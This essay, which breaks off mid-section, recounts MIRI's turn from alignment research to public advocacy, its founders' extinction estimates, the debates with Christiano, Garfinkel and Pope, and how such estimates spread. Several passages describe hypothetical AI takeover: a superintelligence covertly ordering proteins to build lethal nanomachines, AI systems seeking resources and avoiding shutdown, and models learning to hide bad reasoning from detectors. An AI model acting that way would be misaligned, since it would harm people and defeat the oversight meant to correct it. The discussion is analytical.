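# MIRI's turn from technical research to public advocacy, and how it spread its founders' estimates of AI extinction

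## MIRI, its founders' estimates of extinction, and how an estimate spreads

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist, started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For most of its life it worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even once it is more capable than they are. In 2023 its main work became public advocacy. It now advocates an enforced international halt to progress towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks) for as long as safety requires. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president and former executive director, make the case in public. Soares joined years after 2000, but "the founders" here refers to both men because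 they share this role.

MIRI's founders hold an extreme view of the danger, even compared with other people who work on AI risk. In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer* listed some estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. It put Yudkowsky above 90 percent, the average person working in alignment at about 30, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10 to 20. By September 2026, such estimates had spread beyond specialists. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that AI researchers put odds of 10 percent, 20 percent or far more on catastrophe. It is hard to tell how much of this alarm goes back to MIRI's founders, because an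 opinion can become common around a famous person without that person having changed anyone's mind.

### Why researchers listened

TIME (2023) counted Yudkowsky among the founders of the alignment field. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the concern.

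Yudkowsky also helped build the industry he now wants to stop. The details here come from *DoomsdAI*, a reprint in the Indian newspaper DT Next of the 2025 New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. The same year he began a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, to teach his ideas about reasoning. It grew to more than 600,000 words, and the profile's reporter routinely meets employees of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that it inspired their choice of career.

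Opponents also treat Yudkowsky as the person to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to answer critics who say that the three men's AI work will destroy the world. They found no standard argument or text that unites the AI safety community, but they saw Yudkowsky as its central figure, so they replied to him and Soares.

### From building superintelligence to stopping it

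MIRI began with the opposite aim, to get smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), it assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky also feared nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms). Garfinkel quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, aged about twenty, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and that someone would almost certainly misuse it. He therefore thought superintelligence had to come first. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build a transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

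Yudkowsky changed his mind about morality when he looked into how to make such a system friendly. He concluded that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, which he calls orthogonality, so a system does not become kinder as it becomes smarter. Around 2003 the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities, including the rationality community, whose members try to improve their reasoning. Many of them read LessWrong, the community blog Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and some later took jobs at MIRI.

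In 2013 MIRI moved to what it called Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how a goal-directed system reasons and what could make it safe. Soares described one of the problems in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The task was to find a simple mathematical model of an AI that lets its makers correct its goal after setting it wrongly. People proposed solutions, the researchers found a flaw in each, and Soares inferred that the real problem would be no easier than the simplified one. MIRI also held workshops to interest eminent mathematicians in alignment, which "never really flew". In 2017 it switched to engineering-heavy research, and at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this push had largely failed.

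Garfinkel used the early part of this history to argue for caution, because some of Yudkowsky's earlier confident, dramatic views about technology had turned out wrong. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, for example, Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to set off an explosion in machine intelligence, whereas huge amounts of computing power and data have driven the progress since. Garfinkel advised giving Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk at length. He acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen bad predictions, and he later wrote that in a second version of the post he would either drop the claim about how much weight to give or defend it more explicitly. The examples do suggest a habit of overconfidence, but, as Garfinkel pointed out, they have no bearing on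 the present argument for extinction.

### The founders' numbers

The most precise figure appears in the New York Times profile published on 12 September 2025. When Yudkowsky first met the reporter, he told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI was going to kill him. TIME had reported a figure of 99 percent two years before the profile. In his own writing, Yudkowsky tends to make a flat statement rather than give a percentage, as in his April 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which Lawfare quotes, and his March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

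Soares once worked out an estimate step by step in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reply to an April 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He made a looser comparison on New Zealand radio, in RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025). MIRI itself states its position in *The Problem* (2024).

| Who and when | Probability | Outcome and deadline | Condition | Source |
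|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, early 2010s | "around the 50% range", as he recalls | Doom from AI, no date | None given | Garfinkel |
| Yudkowsky, April 2022 | No number; survival is "unattainable" | AI kills everyone, no date | None given | Lawfare |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | No number; "everyone will die" | Death of everyone, no date | "If we go ahead on this" | His TIME article |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | 99% | AI wipes out humanity, no date | None given | TIME |
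| Yudkowsky, before September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter, so within his lifetime | None given | The New York Times |
| Soares, on the April 2021 report | 77%, which seemed to him "a bit too low" | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | None: the figure allows for the systems not arriving | His comments |
| MIRI, December 2024 | No number; "the expected outcome" | Human extinction, no date | Superintelligence built with anything like present understanding or methods | MIRI |
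| Soares, October 2025 | No number; "a death sentence" | Death of everyone, no date | Superhuman AI built soon, with anything like modern methods | Clearer Thinking |
| Soares, October 2025 | Higher than the chance of finishing high school | Someone born today dies from something AI does | None given | RNZ |

Both of Yudkowsky's very high percentages were reported by journalists, and neither has a condition attached. The April 2022 entry is disputed. Garfinkel took Yudkowsky's writing at that time to express a virtually 100 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and TIME read the post as estimating a 0 percent chance of survival. Yudkowsky has replied that the post was about fighting for changes in log-odds and gave no absolute number. (Log-odds measure a chance by the ratio of success to failure, so improving humanity's odds from 1:1,000 to 1:100 counts as much as improving them from 1:10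 to 1:1.) He is right that a log-odds framing does not fix a number, but readers could reasonably take the word "unattainable" to mean a chance close to zero.

Soares's 77 percent is the only estimate broken down into parts. He gave an 85 percent chance that by 2070 people can feasibly build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over humans would bring them. If so, he gave a 95 percent chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe versions that look attractive to deploy. If that is also true, he gave a 95 percent chance that the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Multiplying the three gives 77 percent, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent. Soares called his numbers quick and dirty. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from having more time than he expected, and he told Carlsmith that he would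 give much better odds of survival if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

His radio remark, which RNZ paraphrased, implies at least a nearly even chance that AI will kill a given child within about eighteen years. Most children who live to eighteen finish school, so death by AI would have to be about that likely to be more probable than finishing school.

On other occasions the founders decline to give a number. "Stop making up these numbers," Yudkowsky told the Times reporter, according to DT Next's reprint. He complained that people now trade probabilities of everybody dying the way they used to trade astrological signs. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he argues that a useful estimate has to depend on what people do, and that two people with the same number may have quite different pictures of the world. He adds that forcing a rough intuition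 into a figure may damage the intuition, that most people have no training in stating calibrated probabilities, and that in practice people use the number as a badge. He would rather ask which minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. He already held this position in 2008, when he advised that "Numbers should come from numbers," as quoted by a commenter on the same post.

Other commenters were unconvinced. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without giving an overall conclusion, particularly for someone as opinionated as Yudkowsky. Another argued that "Death with Dignity" had predictably led people to ask each other for their p(doom), though people in the San Francisco Bay Area were apparently doing so before that post came out.

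### What a condition does to a number

Several estimates in the table are conditional, usually on somebody building superintelligence with present methods. An unconditional estimate also has to account for the chance that nobody does.

In an invented example, someone believes that superintelligence built with present methods has a 95 percent chance of causing extinction, and that there is a 70 percent chance that it will be built that way. The risk from that route is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5 percent. The other 30 percent covers a halt, a technical dead end and superintelligence built by some safer method. If the chance of extinction across those cases is 10 percent overall, they add 3 percentage points, which brings the unconditional estimate to 69.5 percent.

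If the same person becomes hopeful about a treaty and cuts the 70 percent chance that superintelligence is built to 30, this route to extinction contributes 28.5 percent instead of 66.5, although their opinion of the technology has not changed. Someone who is 95 percent sure that superintelligence is coming but gives it only a 70 percent chance of killing everyone also arrives at 66.5, with a different view of both the politics and the engineering. These examples illustrate Yudkowsky's complaint that people can give the same number while holding different models.

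Soares's last two factors multiply to about 90 percent, which is roughly his conditional estimate once the systems are feasible. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is also conditional. If it is unconditional, it leaves a combined chance of half a percent for every way of surviving, including a successful halt. Yet MIRI wrote that shifts in opinion during 2023 had given it "a glimmer of hope" for government action, and anyone who gives a life-saving halt even a 5 percent chance cannot hold 99.5 percent overall. So Yudkowsky either meant the figure conditionally or expected almost nothing from politics when he gave it, and the reporter did not record which.

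People also tend to drop the conditions on an estimate when they repeat it. A commenter on the p(doom) post predicted that one person would answer the question about present techniques and another would repeat the answer as a forecast of what will happen. The commenter also thought the condition was misleading, because whoever builds superintelligence will use the techniques available then, which may be safer.

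### Three ways an estimate passes on

Suppose a student reads Yudkowsky for a year and then puts the chance of AI doom at 90 percent. He may have persuaded her, meaning that she followed the argument, found it sound and would hold the view whoever had written it. She may instead be deferring, believing it because someone she trusts does, without having checked the reasons. Or the explanation may be selection, meaning that she already held the view and sought out Yudkowsky because of it.

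Garfinkel grants that a beginner should take account of what an experienced and respected person thinks, but deference causes trouble when people lose track of who is deferring to whom. If Ann adopts Yudkowsky's estimate and Bob adopts Ann's, a newcomer who meets all three sees three worried people, though only Yudkowsky formed his own estimate. Garfinkel calls such chains deference cascades. He was most concerned about newcomers, who lean towards well-known figures and may not know how widely views differ. His evidence was his own impression and some anecdotes.

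The remedy is to keep two numbers, one based on the arguments alone (an independent impression) and one that also allows for what others think. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, seems to do this. Soares told Clearer Thinking that Hinton's personal figure for the risk is nearer 50 percent, and that he gives a lower one in public partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

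Selection can raise a group's average estimate even if nobody changes their mind. If a hundred people who average 20 percent admit a hundred newcomers who already average 60 percent, the group's average doubles to 40 percent. The average also rises when people with low estimates leave. Another commenter on the p(doom) post noticed that people with high estimates often recommend ignoring people with low ones, and vice versa, which would sort people into camps.

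Different evidence bears on each route:

- Asking the same people before and after they meet the argument separates selection from the other two. If individual estimates stay put while the group's average climbs, the group has recruited people who agreed beforehand. A single survey cannot show this, however large it is.
- An experiment could give some readers the argument without the author's name or number, and others the name and number without the argument. Movement in the first group points to persuasion, movement in the second to deference.
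- Where nobody has run an experiment, it helps to know what would change a person's mind. Someone who was persuaded should move when a premise fails. Someone who defers should move on hearing that Yudkowsky has changed his view, or that his past forecasts were poor.
- People can state their independent impression and their final estimate separately. The gap between the two is a direct, if self-reported, measure of deference.

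The form of an estimate is weaker evidence of where it came from. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the founders' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's thesis is the conditional claim in its title, and that the book does not call for more than 90 percent confidence in that claim. If that is right, a reader who finishes the book and gives an unconditional estimate of 99 percent probably got the figure elsewhere.

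In practice the routes mix. A person may read Yudkowsky on a friend's recommendation, follow half of the argument and take the rest on trust, and few people can remember years later which parts they took on trust. The estimates in Alexander's 2023 list average about 30 percent, far below Yudkowsky's 90, so the field did not simply copy its most famous member. But the average might have been 10 percent without him, and a list from a single moment can't show whether it would have been.

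## 2020–2022: MIRI judges its research to have failed and publishes its pessimism

In December 2020, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told supporters in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that MIRI's main line of research, the project he had been most excited about, "has, at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI was not short of money. It expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year, and it skipped its winter fundraiser partly because donors had already given so much.

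### The research MIRI gave up

Developers build modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its outputs. These systems work, but nobody designs their reasoning, and it is very hard to read afterwards. Soares wanted a foundation for capable AI that people could align and that did not rely on gradient descent. MIRI began this research in 2017 and had described its aims as finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", working out which parts of thinking could be made very transparent, and experimenting with particular alignment problems.

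Soares gave up partly because the work was slow. He thought that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do all the mental work humans can) was close enough, and alignment hard enough, that slow research would not finish in time. He did not know whether the project had failed because his team carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* gave a milder account, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and a search for new approaches.

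Soares's possible explanations differ in whether other people could succeed with the idea. They might if his team executed it badly, but probably not if the problem is too hard. MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders could not judge which explanation was right. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most proposals from other researchers, and losing faith in their own did not make them more hopeful about the alternatives. A MIRI employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) called "the research push of 2020/2021" the right bet, but said it produced essentially nothing.

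### The conversations of late 2021

The founders now had more time to explain their views. Besides looking for a better plan, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 mainly talking to others who work on AI risk and writing up its background beliefs. In November 2021 it published long transcripts of discussions between Yudkowsky, Soares and others, including Christiano, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

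Yudkowsky gave no percentage in the best-known passage. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". He thought the remaining option was to prepare for a miracle, meaning a surprise that proved his picture of the world wrong in a helpful direction. When an anonymous participant asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were its dictator, he first said he didn't know. He did want somebody to build the capacity to run large, unpublished machine-learning projects staffed by trustworthy people. He thought nearly everyone in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems. He considered Christiano a partial exception for at least trying to have foundational ideas, although Yudkowsky thought all of them were wrong.

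These transcripts were hard to follow even for insiders. One reader pointed out that Scott Alexander had taken the time to summarise one. Another could not see why the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano mattered, since both thought alignment was hard enough that AI companies should be far more careful. This reader thought they seemed to differ mainly about what the world would look like shortly before the end. That difference greatly affected their estimates, because a more gradual approach to superintelligence gives people more chances to learn from mistakes.

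### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky posted "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, under a title that announced it as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote for people who already worried about AI, and discussed their researchers and laboratories without introducing them. "MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't," he wrote. He called survival unattainable and said that doubling humanity's chances would take them from 0 percent to 0 percent.

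He asked readers to measure their work by how much it improved the log-odds of survival, and to think of that improvement as dignity, which gave them a reason to carry on even when the absolute gain was tiny. He also warned them not to let desperation lead them to assume a favourite scheme will work just because everyone dies otherwise. People who make one such assumption, he argued, tend to make several more and end up planning for a world that doesn't exist. He told readers not to lie to keep others calm or break their ethical rules for a last-ditch plan.

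In the last answer of the post, Yudkowsky claimed that it was all an April Fools' joke, then undercut the claim. A MIRI employee wrote in a comment that only the title and this answer were jokes, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed the comment. According to the employee, such pessimism was not new at MIRI. In 2014 the Financial Times had reported that Soares saw only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. But not everyone at MIRI shared the founders' estimate. In a survey about a year before the post, five researchers there put the chance of failure at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent, though they may not represent the whole staff.

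Much of the criticism was about morale and did not examine the estimate itself. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but objected that Yudkowsky's framing was depressing and demotivating. Another prominent reply said the attitude amounted to giving up.

Other readers found the post motivating. One wrote that it and a report on why certain alignment strategies fail had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Another was motivated by the thought that they, their family and any future children would die soon. This reader now valued the years of healthy life they hoped to secure for others at around 40 percent of what they had thought. These comments are early evidence of people acting on the founders' outlook, though it is hard to tell whether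 they were persuaded or deferring. Yudkowsky gave few reasons for his estimate in the post, so anyone who adopted it from the post alone was mostly taking his word for it.

### "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky set out his reasons two months later, on 5 June, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He was again writing for insiders, and assumed that they already accepted orthogonality and instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown). He told everyone else to find another introduction.

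Yudkowsky's standard for success was low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some world-changing task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He claimed that developers using existing techniques were not on course to get the chance of killing everyone much below certainty. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they would have to find the right methods in limited time and apply them correctly on the first try where failure could kill everyone.

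Yudkowsky argued in some of the list's 43 items that if the leading laboratory held back, others would be able to destroy the world about two years later, so building only weak, safe systems would solve nothing. He wrote that somebody had to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, although he said he did not advocate this. He warned that any AI capable of a pivotal act would also be able to kill everyone.

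Most of the list covers technical problems. Developers can only train a system safely while it is too weak to do much harm, so its good behaviour has to survive a large jump in ability. Yudkowsky expected that it wouldn't, and compared training to evolution, which selected humans purely for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. He also argued that a system's abilities carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour does. Inspection wouldn't solve the problem, because developers can't read the system's reasoning, and training it against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have ones that are harder to detect.

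These items support one another because each rules out a different way to avoid extinction. Yudkowsky answers the proposal to use only weak AI with the argument about competitors, and the proposal to train a strong AI carefully with the argument about the jump in ability. His near-certainty depends on all such proposals failing.

In the last items, which are about people, Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and couldn't recognise progress if it happened. "There's no plan," he wrote. He also wrote that reading the list would not make anyone a core alignment researcher, since that took the ability to write it unprompted. This gave readers very little to do. One LessWrong user complained to Yudkowsky that a large proportion of people concluded from his writing that they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution, because they were not him.

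He also ruled out halting AGI development, the policy MIRI would soon adopt. He argued that humanity couldn't "just" decide not to build AGI, because even if every powerful actor held back, that would only buy time unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. Until 2023, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to halt.

### Christiano's reply

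Christiano answered the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that there might be no consensus about the danger until it had arrived. He thought no existing alignment plan was likely to work without a lot of changes. In 2019 he had given humanity an even chance of rising to such a challenge, but the response to COVID had since made him less confident.

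Christiano objected mainly to Yudkowsky's argument about the first try. He agreed that developers must get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but he thought they could learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. He expected AI to speed up alignment research well before it could overpower humanity. He saw no need for a single pivotal act, because aligned systems could reduce the risk step by step by advancing safety research and demonstrating the danger convincingly. A commenter under *AGI Ruin* suggested that most of the disagreement about pivotal acts came from different expectations about how quickly AI would improve.

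Christiano also thought evolution was a weak analogy, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought animal breeding was a closer one. He guessed that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might stop working at abilities far beyond it. He doubted that MIRI's failures meant much, since it would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. This is a reasonable objection to treating the December 2020 result as evidence about the whole field, especially as Soares could not say why the project had failed.

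Christiano's remark that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive" also helps explain how two people who agree on so many dangers can give such different estimates. If a plan has to overcome five separate difficulties and has an 80 percent chance of overcoming each, it has only about a 33 percent chance of success, so a long list of difficulties can justify a lot of pessimism about any one plan. But if five unrelated research programmes each have a 10 percent chance of finding a method that works, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does. Yudkowsky could answer that the programmes would fail together, for the same reasons, and that developers still have to pick the working method before the critical try. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how independent the programmes' chances are, which neither list settles.

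Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". A respondent who had debated Yudkowsky agreed, and thought that someone who understood these ideas well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain. But Christiano admitted that he had stated most of his own disagreements without argument. Readers who could not settle the technical points themselves had two confident lists to choose between, and many must have been tempted to side with the author they trusted more.

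Another commenter said they had privately written a list of objections to "AGI Ruin", much of which matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky, evidently, replied "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people kept their disagreements to themselves until Christiano spoke up, and thought the same reticence explained why the tone of talk about AI safety had shifted so quickly once he himself "came right out and was first to say everybody's dead". If he was right, some of the apparent rise in pessimism in 2022 occurred because his posts had made people willing to admit what they already believed. One reader, however, replied that the list had made alignment seem easier, because they had expected a pessimistic post and were relieved that it contained no new kind of obstacle.

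*Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, which shared Christiano's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, favored it over anything else on the subject but said it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's post.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after "Death with Dignity" appeared and posted it on the same forum on 19 June 2022. He asked whether Yudkowsky's past forecasts were a reason to trust his current one, and left aside the arguments that AI would cause extinction.

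Garfinkel counted two of them as fairly clear failures: the prediction of nanotechnology by 2010 and the plan for a small team to build a transhuman AI at about the same time. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute had also promoted Flare, a programming language meant for that AI, claiming it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel acknowledged that bringing up the nanotechnology essay might be unfair, given Yudkowsky's age at the time. He used it anyway because it closely resembled the present forecast. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

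Yudkowsky's forecast in the 2008 debate with Hanson, where he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", is harder to judge. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of a hundred billion billion in not much more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons weak. One was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Another was that a modest difference in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, so a small insight might produce an equally large leap in machines. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI they were arguing about, so the forecast has not strictly failed, but progress up to 2022 had looked more like what Hanson expected.

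Garfinkel's remaining examples depend on accepting other people's criticisms. He thought that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps and did not justify even his estimate at the time of around 50 percent. In 2016 Yudkowsky emphasised "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising some numerical score. The researcher Rohin Shah and others objected that people can infer little or nothing from these arguments about how future AI systems will behave. Garfinkel agreed with them but did not know how many alignment researchers would.

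Christiano also cited Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group would build real AI, and his wrong prediction that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they later found. He complained more broadly that many of Yudkowsky's predictions only apply at a later stage of AI development, which makes Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thought would test his intuitions.

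In the comments on Garfinkel's post, one person agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident and that nobody should adopt his literal probabilities, but argued that people should correct for this and then give a good deal of weight to the rest of his worldview. To a grant-maker, for instance, the commenter thought an expert's reasons matter more than whether each probability is well calibrated. Another commenter replied that being an unusually innovative thinker doesn't mean your probabilities deserve unusual weight. Both can be right, because a grant-maker can fund work on a danger Yudkowsky noticed early without trusting his probabilities. A newcomer who repeats his near-certainty of doom is trusting them, which even the first commenter advised against.

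### The end of 2022

By the end of the year, the founders' pessimism was well known in the small community that had argued about it. "Death with Dignity" had drawn more than 500 comments on LessWrong, and Garfinkel thought a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be. The discussion continued into LessWrong's review of the year's posts, for which one member wrote a *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AGI Ruin* is an audio version of the list for people taking introductory courses.

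There is much less evidence that the estimates had reached a wider audience. MIRI says its outreach before 2023 was mostly to people who might do technical work. Its newsletter stopped after July 2022 and did not resume until April 2024, according to MIRI (2024). Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that "normies" had begun to notice the danger about two years earlier, but he published his own account of it on specialist forums, for readers he expected to know the field's vocabulary and the names of its leading figures.

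## 2023: the first appeals to the public and what they changed

After twenty years of work on AI risk, Yudkowsky had concluded that everyone was going to die, and he felt burned out. At the start of 2023 he was on something of a sabbatical and had time for podcasts. On 20 February the cryptocurrency show Bankless released a 98-minute interview with him, *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to begin with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in late 2022, and end with what AI meant for cryptocurrency, but by the end of the interview they saw no point in discussing cryptocurrency.

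### The Bankless interview

Yudkowsky told the hosts that ChatGPT itself posed no danger. He was worried about superintelligence, which he compared to a chess engine. A weaker player can't predict the engine's moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, he couldn't say what a superintelligence would do, but he expected it to find some use for the atoms in people's bodies unless it cared about people, and he said nobody knew how to make it care. In his example, the AI emails instructions to laboratories that make proteins to order and pays somebody to mix the proteins. It uses the mixture to build microscopic machines that multiply in the open air, and a couple of days later everyone on Earth drops dead.

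He repeated the comparison with evolution from "AGI Ruin" and added the example of ice cream. Evolution gave humans a taste for foods that kept their ancestors alive, and people then invented ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat than anything those ancestors ate. He expected AI systems to end up with similarly unintended tastes.

When Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, Yudkowsky gave no percentage. "It looks like me being wrong," he said. He added that mistakes rarely help, just as an error in the design of a first rocket doesn't usually make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because his pessimism is a theory about how hard the engineering is, and an error in that theory could make the problem easier or harder. He would not give a date either, though he could imagine three years or fifteen, but not really fifty.

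His only message to listeners was not to make things worse, and he thought the interview would most likely do more harm than good. He suspected that any hope lay in a technical solution, and said that anyone hoping for a political one had not understood the technical problem.

Adams was badly shaken. He warned listeners to skip the episode if they weren't ready for an existential crisis, and compared Yudkowsky to a doctor telling a patient that an illness is terminal. "I don't even know enough to fully disagree with anything he's saying," he said. In a follow-up session he said that Yudkowsky's sincerity was part of what affected him. This looks a lot like deference, since Adams had heard the argument but could not check it. He did ask for second opinions, and Yudkowsky suggested Christiano, Cotra, the journalist Kelsey Piper and Hanson. Eight episodes later, Bankless released *Eliezer is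 Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*.

### Pope's objections

In March 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, posted a long reply on LessWrong titled *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. It was the first detailed rebuttal by someone in the field of the case as the public had heard it. Pope wanted to answer Yudkowsky's specific arguments because he thought optimists too often ignored them.

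Pope considered the comparison with evolution misleading. Evolution shapes a person's values only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain's way of learning and its basic rewards, and each person then acquires values over a lifetime. Somebody who grows up with ice cream eats it, finds it rewarding and comes to want more. People in the ancestral environment never had that experience, so Pope treated modern and ancestral people as separate learners with different training, whereas Yudkowsky had treated them as one trained system whose behaviour went wrong in a new setting. Pope drew a much less alarming lesson, that a system learns to want what its training rewards, so developers should avoid rewarding things they don't want it to pursue.

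Pope also disputed Yudkowsky's picture of human minds as a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds. He argued that the relevant minds are the ones training tends to produce, and he expected their range to be much narrower. He also rejected the idea that alignment calls for the habits of computer security, where an engineer assumes that a clever attacker will find every flaw. Security, he argued, is unusual among technical fields because it has such attackers. A neural network contains one only if training has put it there, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether training would do so.

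In a brief first response, Yudkowsky said the post was rather long and asked Pope to name his strongest point, so that he could test whether it held up. He also wondered why Pope had answered a simplified, off-the-cuff presentation when more detailed arguments existed elsewhere. That is a fair complaint about a podcast, but the argument from evolution also appears in "AGI Ruin", and new audiences were hearing the podcast version.

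Pope's account of evolution is closer to how developers train AI systems. But the difficulty remains, because developers have to recognise bad behaviour to avoid rewarding it, and Yudkowsky worries about systems that hide it better than people can find it.

### What the TIME article asked for

On 29 March an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Yudkowsky explained in TIME that day why he had not signed. He thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He asked governments for much more:

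- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries
- the shutdown of all large GPU clusters
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient
- tracking of every GPU sold
- immediate international agreements to stop the banned work from moving to another country.

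To enforce the moratorium, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. They should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He argued that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

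Five weeks earlier Yudkowsky had dismissed political solutions. According to the article, he reconsidered because friends had told him how people outside the industry reacted when they first heard of the danger: "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", since it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. The next day he told an interviewer that he had thought governments very unlikely to adopt such a proposal, but that his friends kept telling him otherwise. Under "Death with Dignity" he had advised people who believed in policy to start with something easier, a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous). When a LessWrong member later quoted this to him, Yudkowsky replied that he was still no great optimist about policy, but that "there is just nothing else left."

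The article gave general readers few reasons for its forecast. Yudkowsky compared humanity to a ten-year-old playing a top chess engine, mentioned that laboratories make proteins from emailed DNA sequences, and wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" expected everyone to die. He left out most of the argument in "AGI Ruin" about why training would fail. Readers persuaded by the article had mostly taken his word for it, as readers of "Death with Dignity" had a year before. He also included an email from his partner about her daughter Nina losing a tooth, and wrote of the grief of thinking that Nina would not grow up.

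### How people read the passage on force

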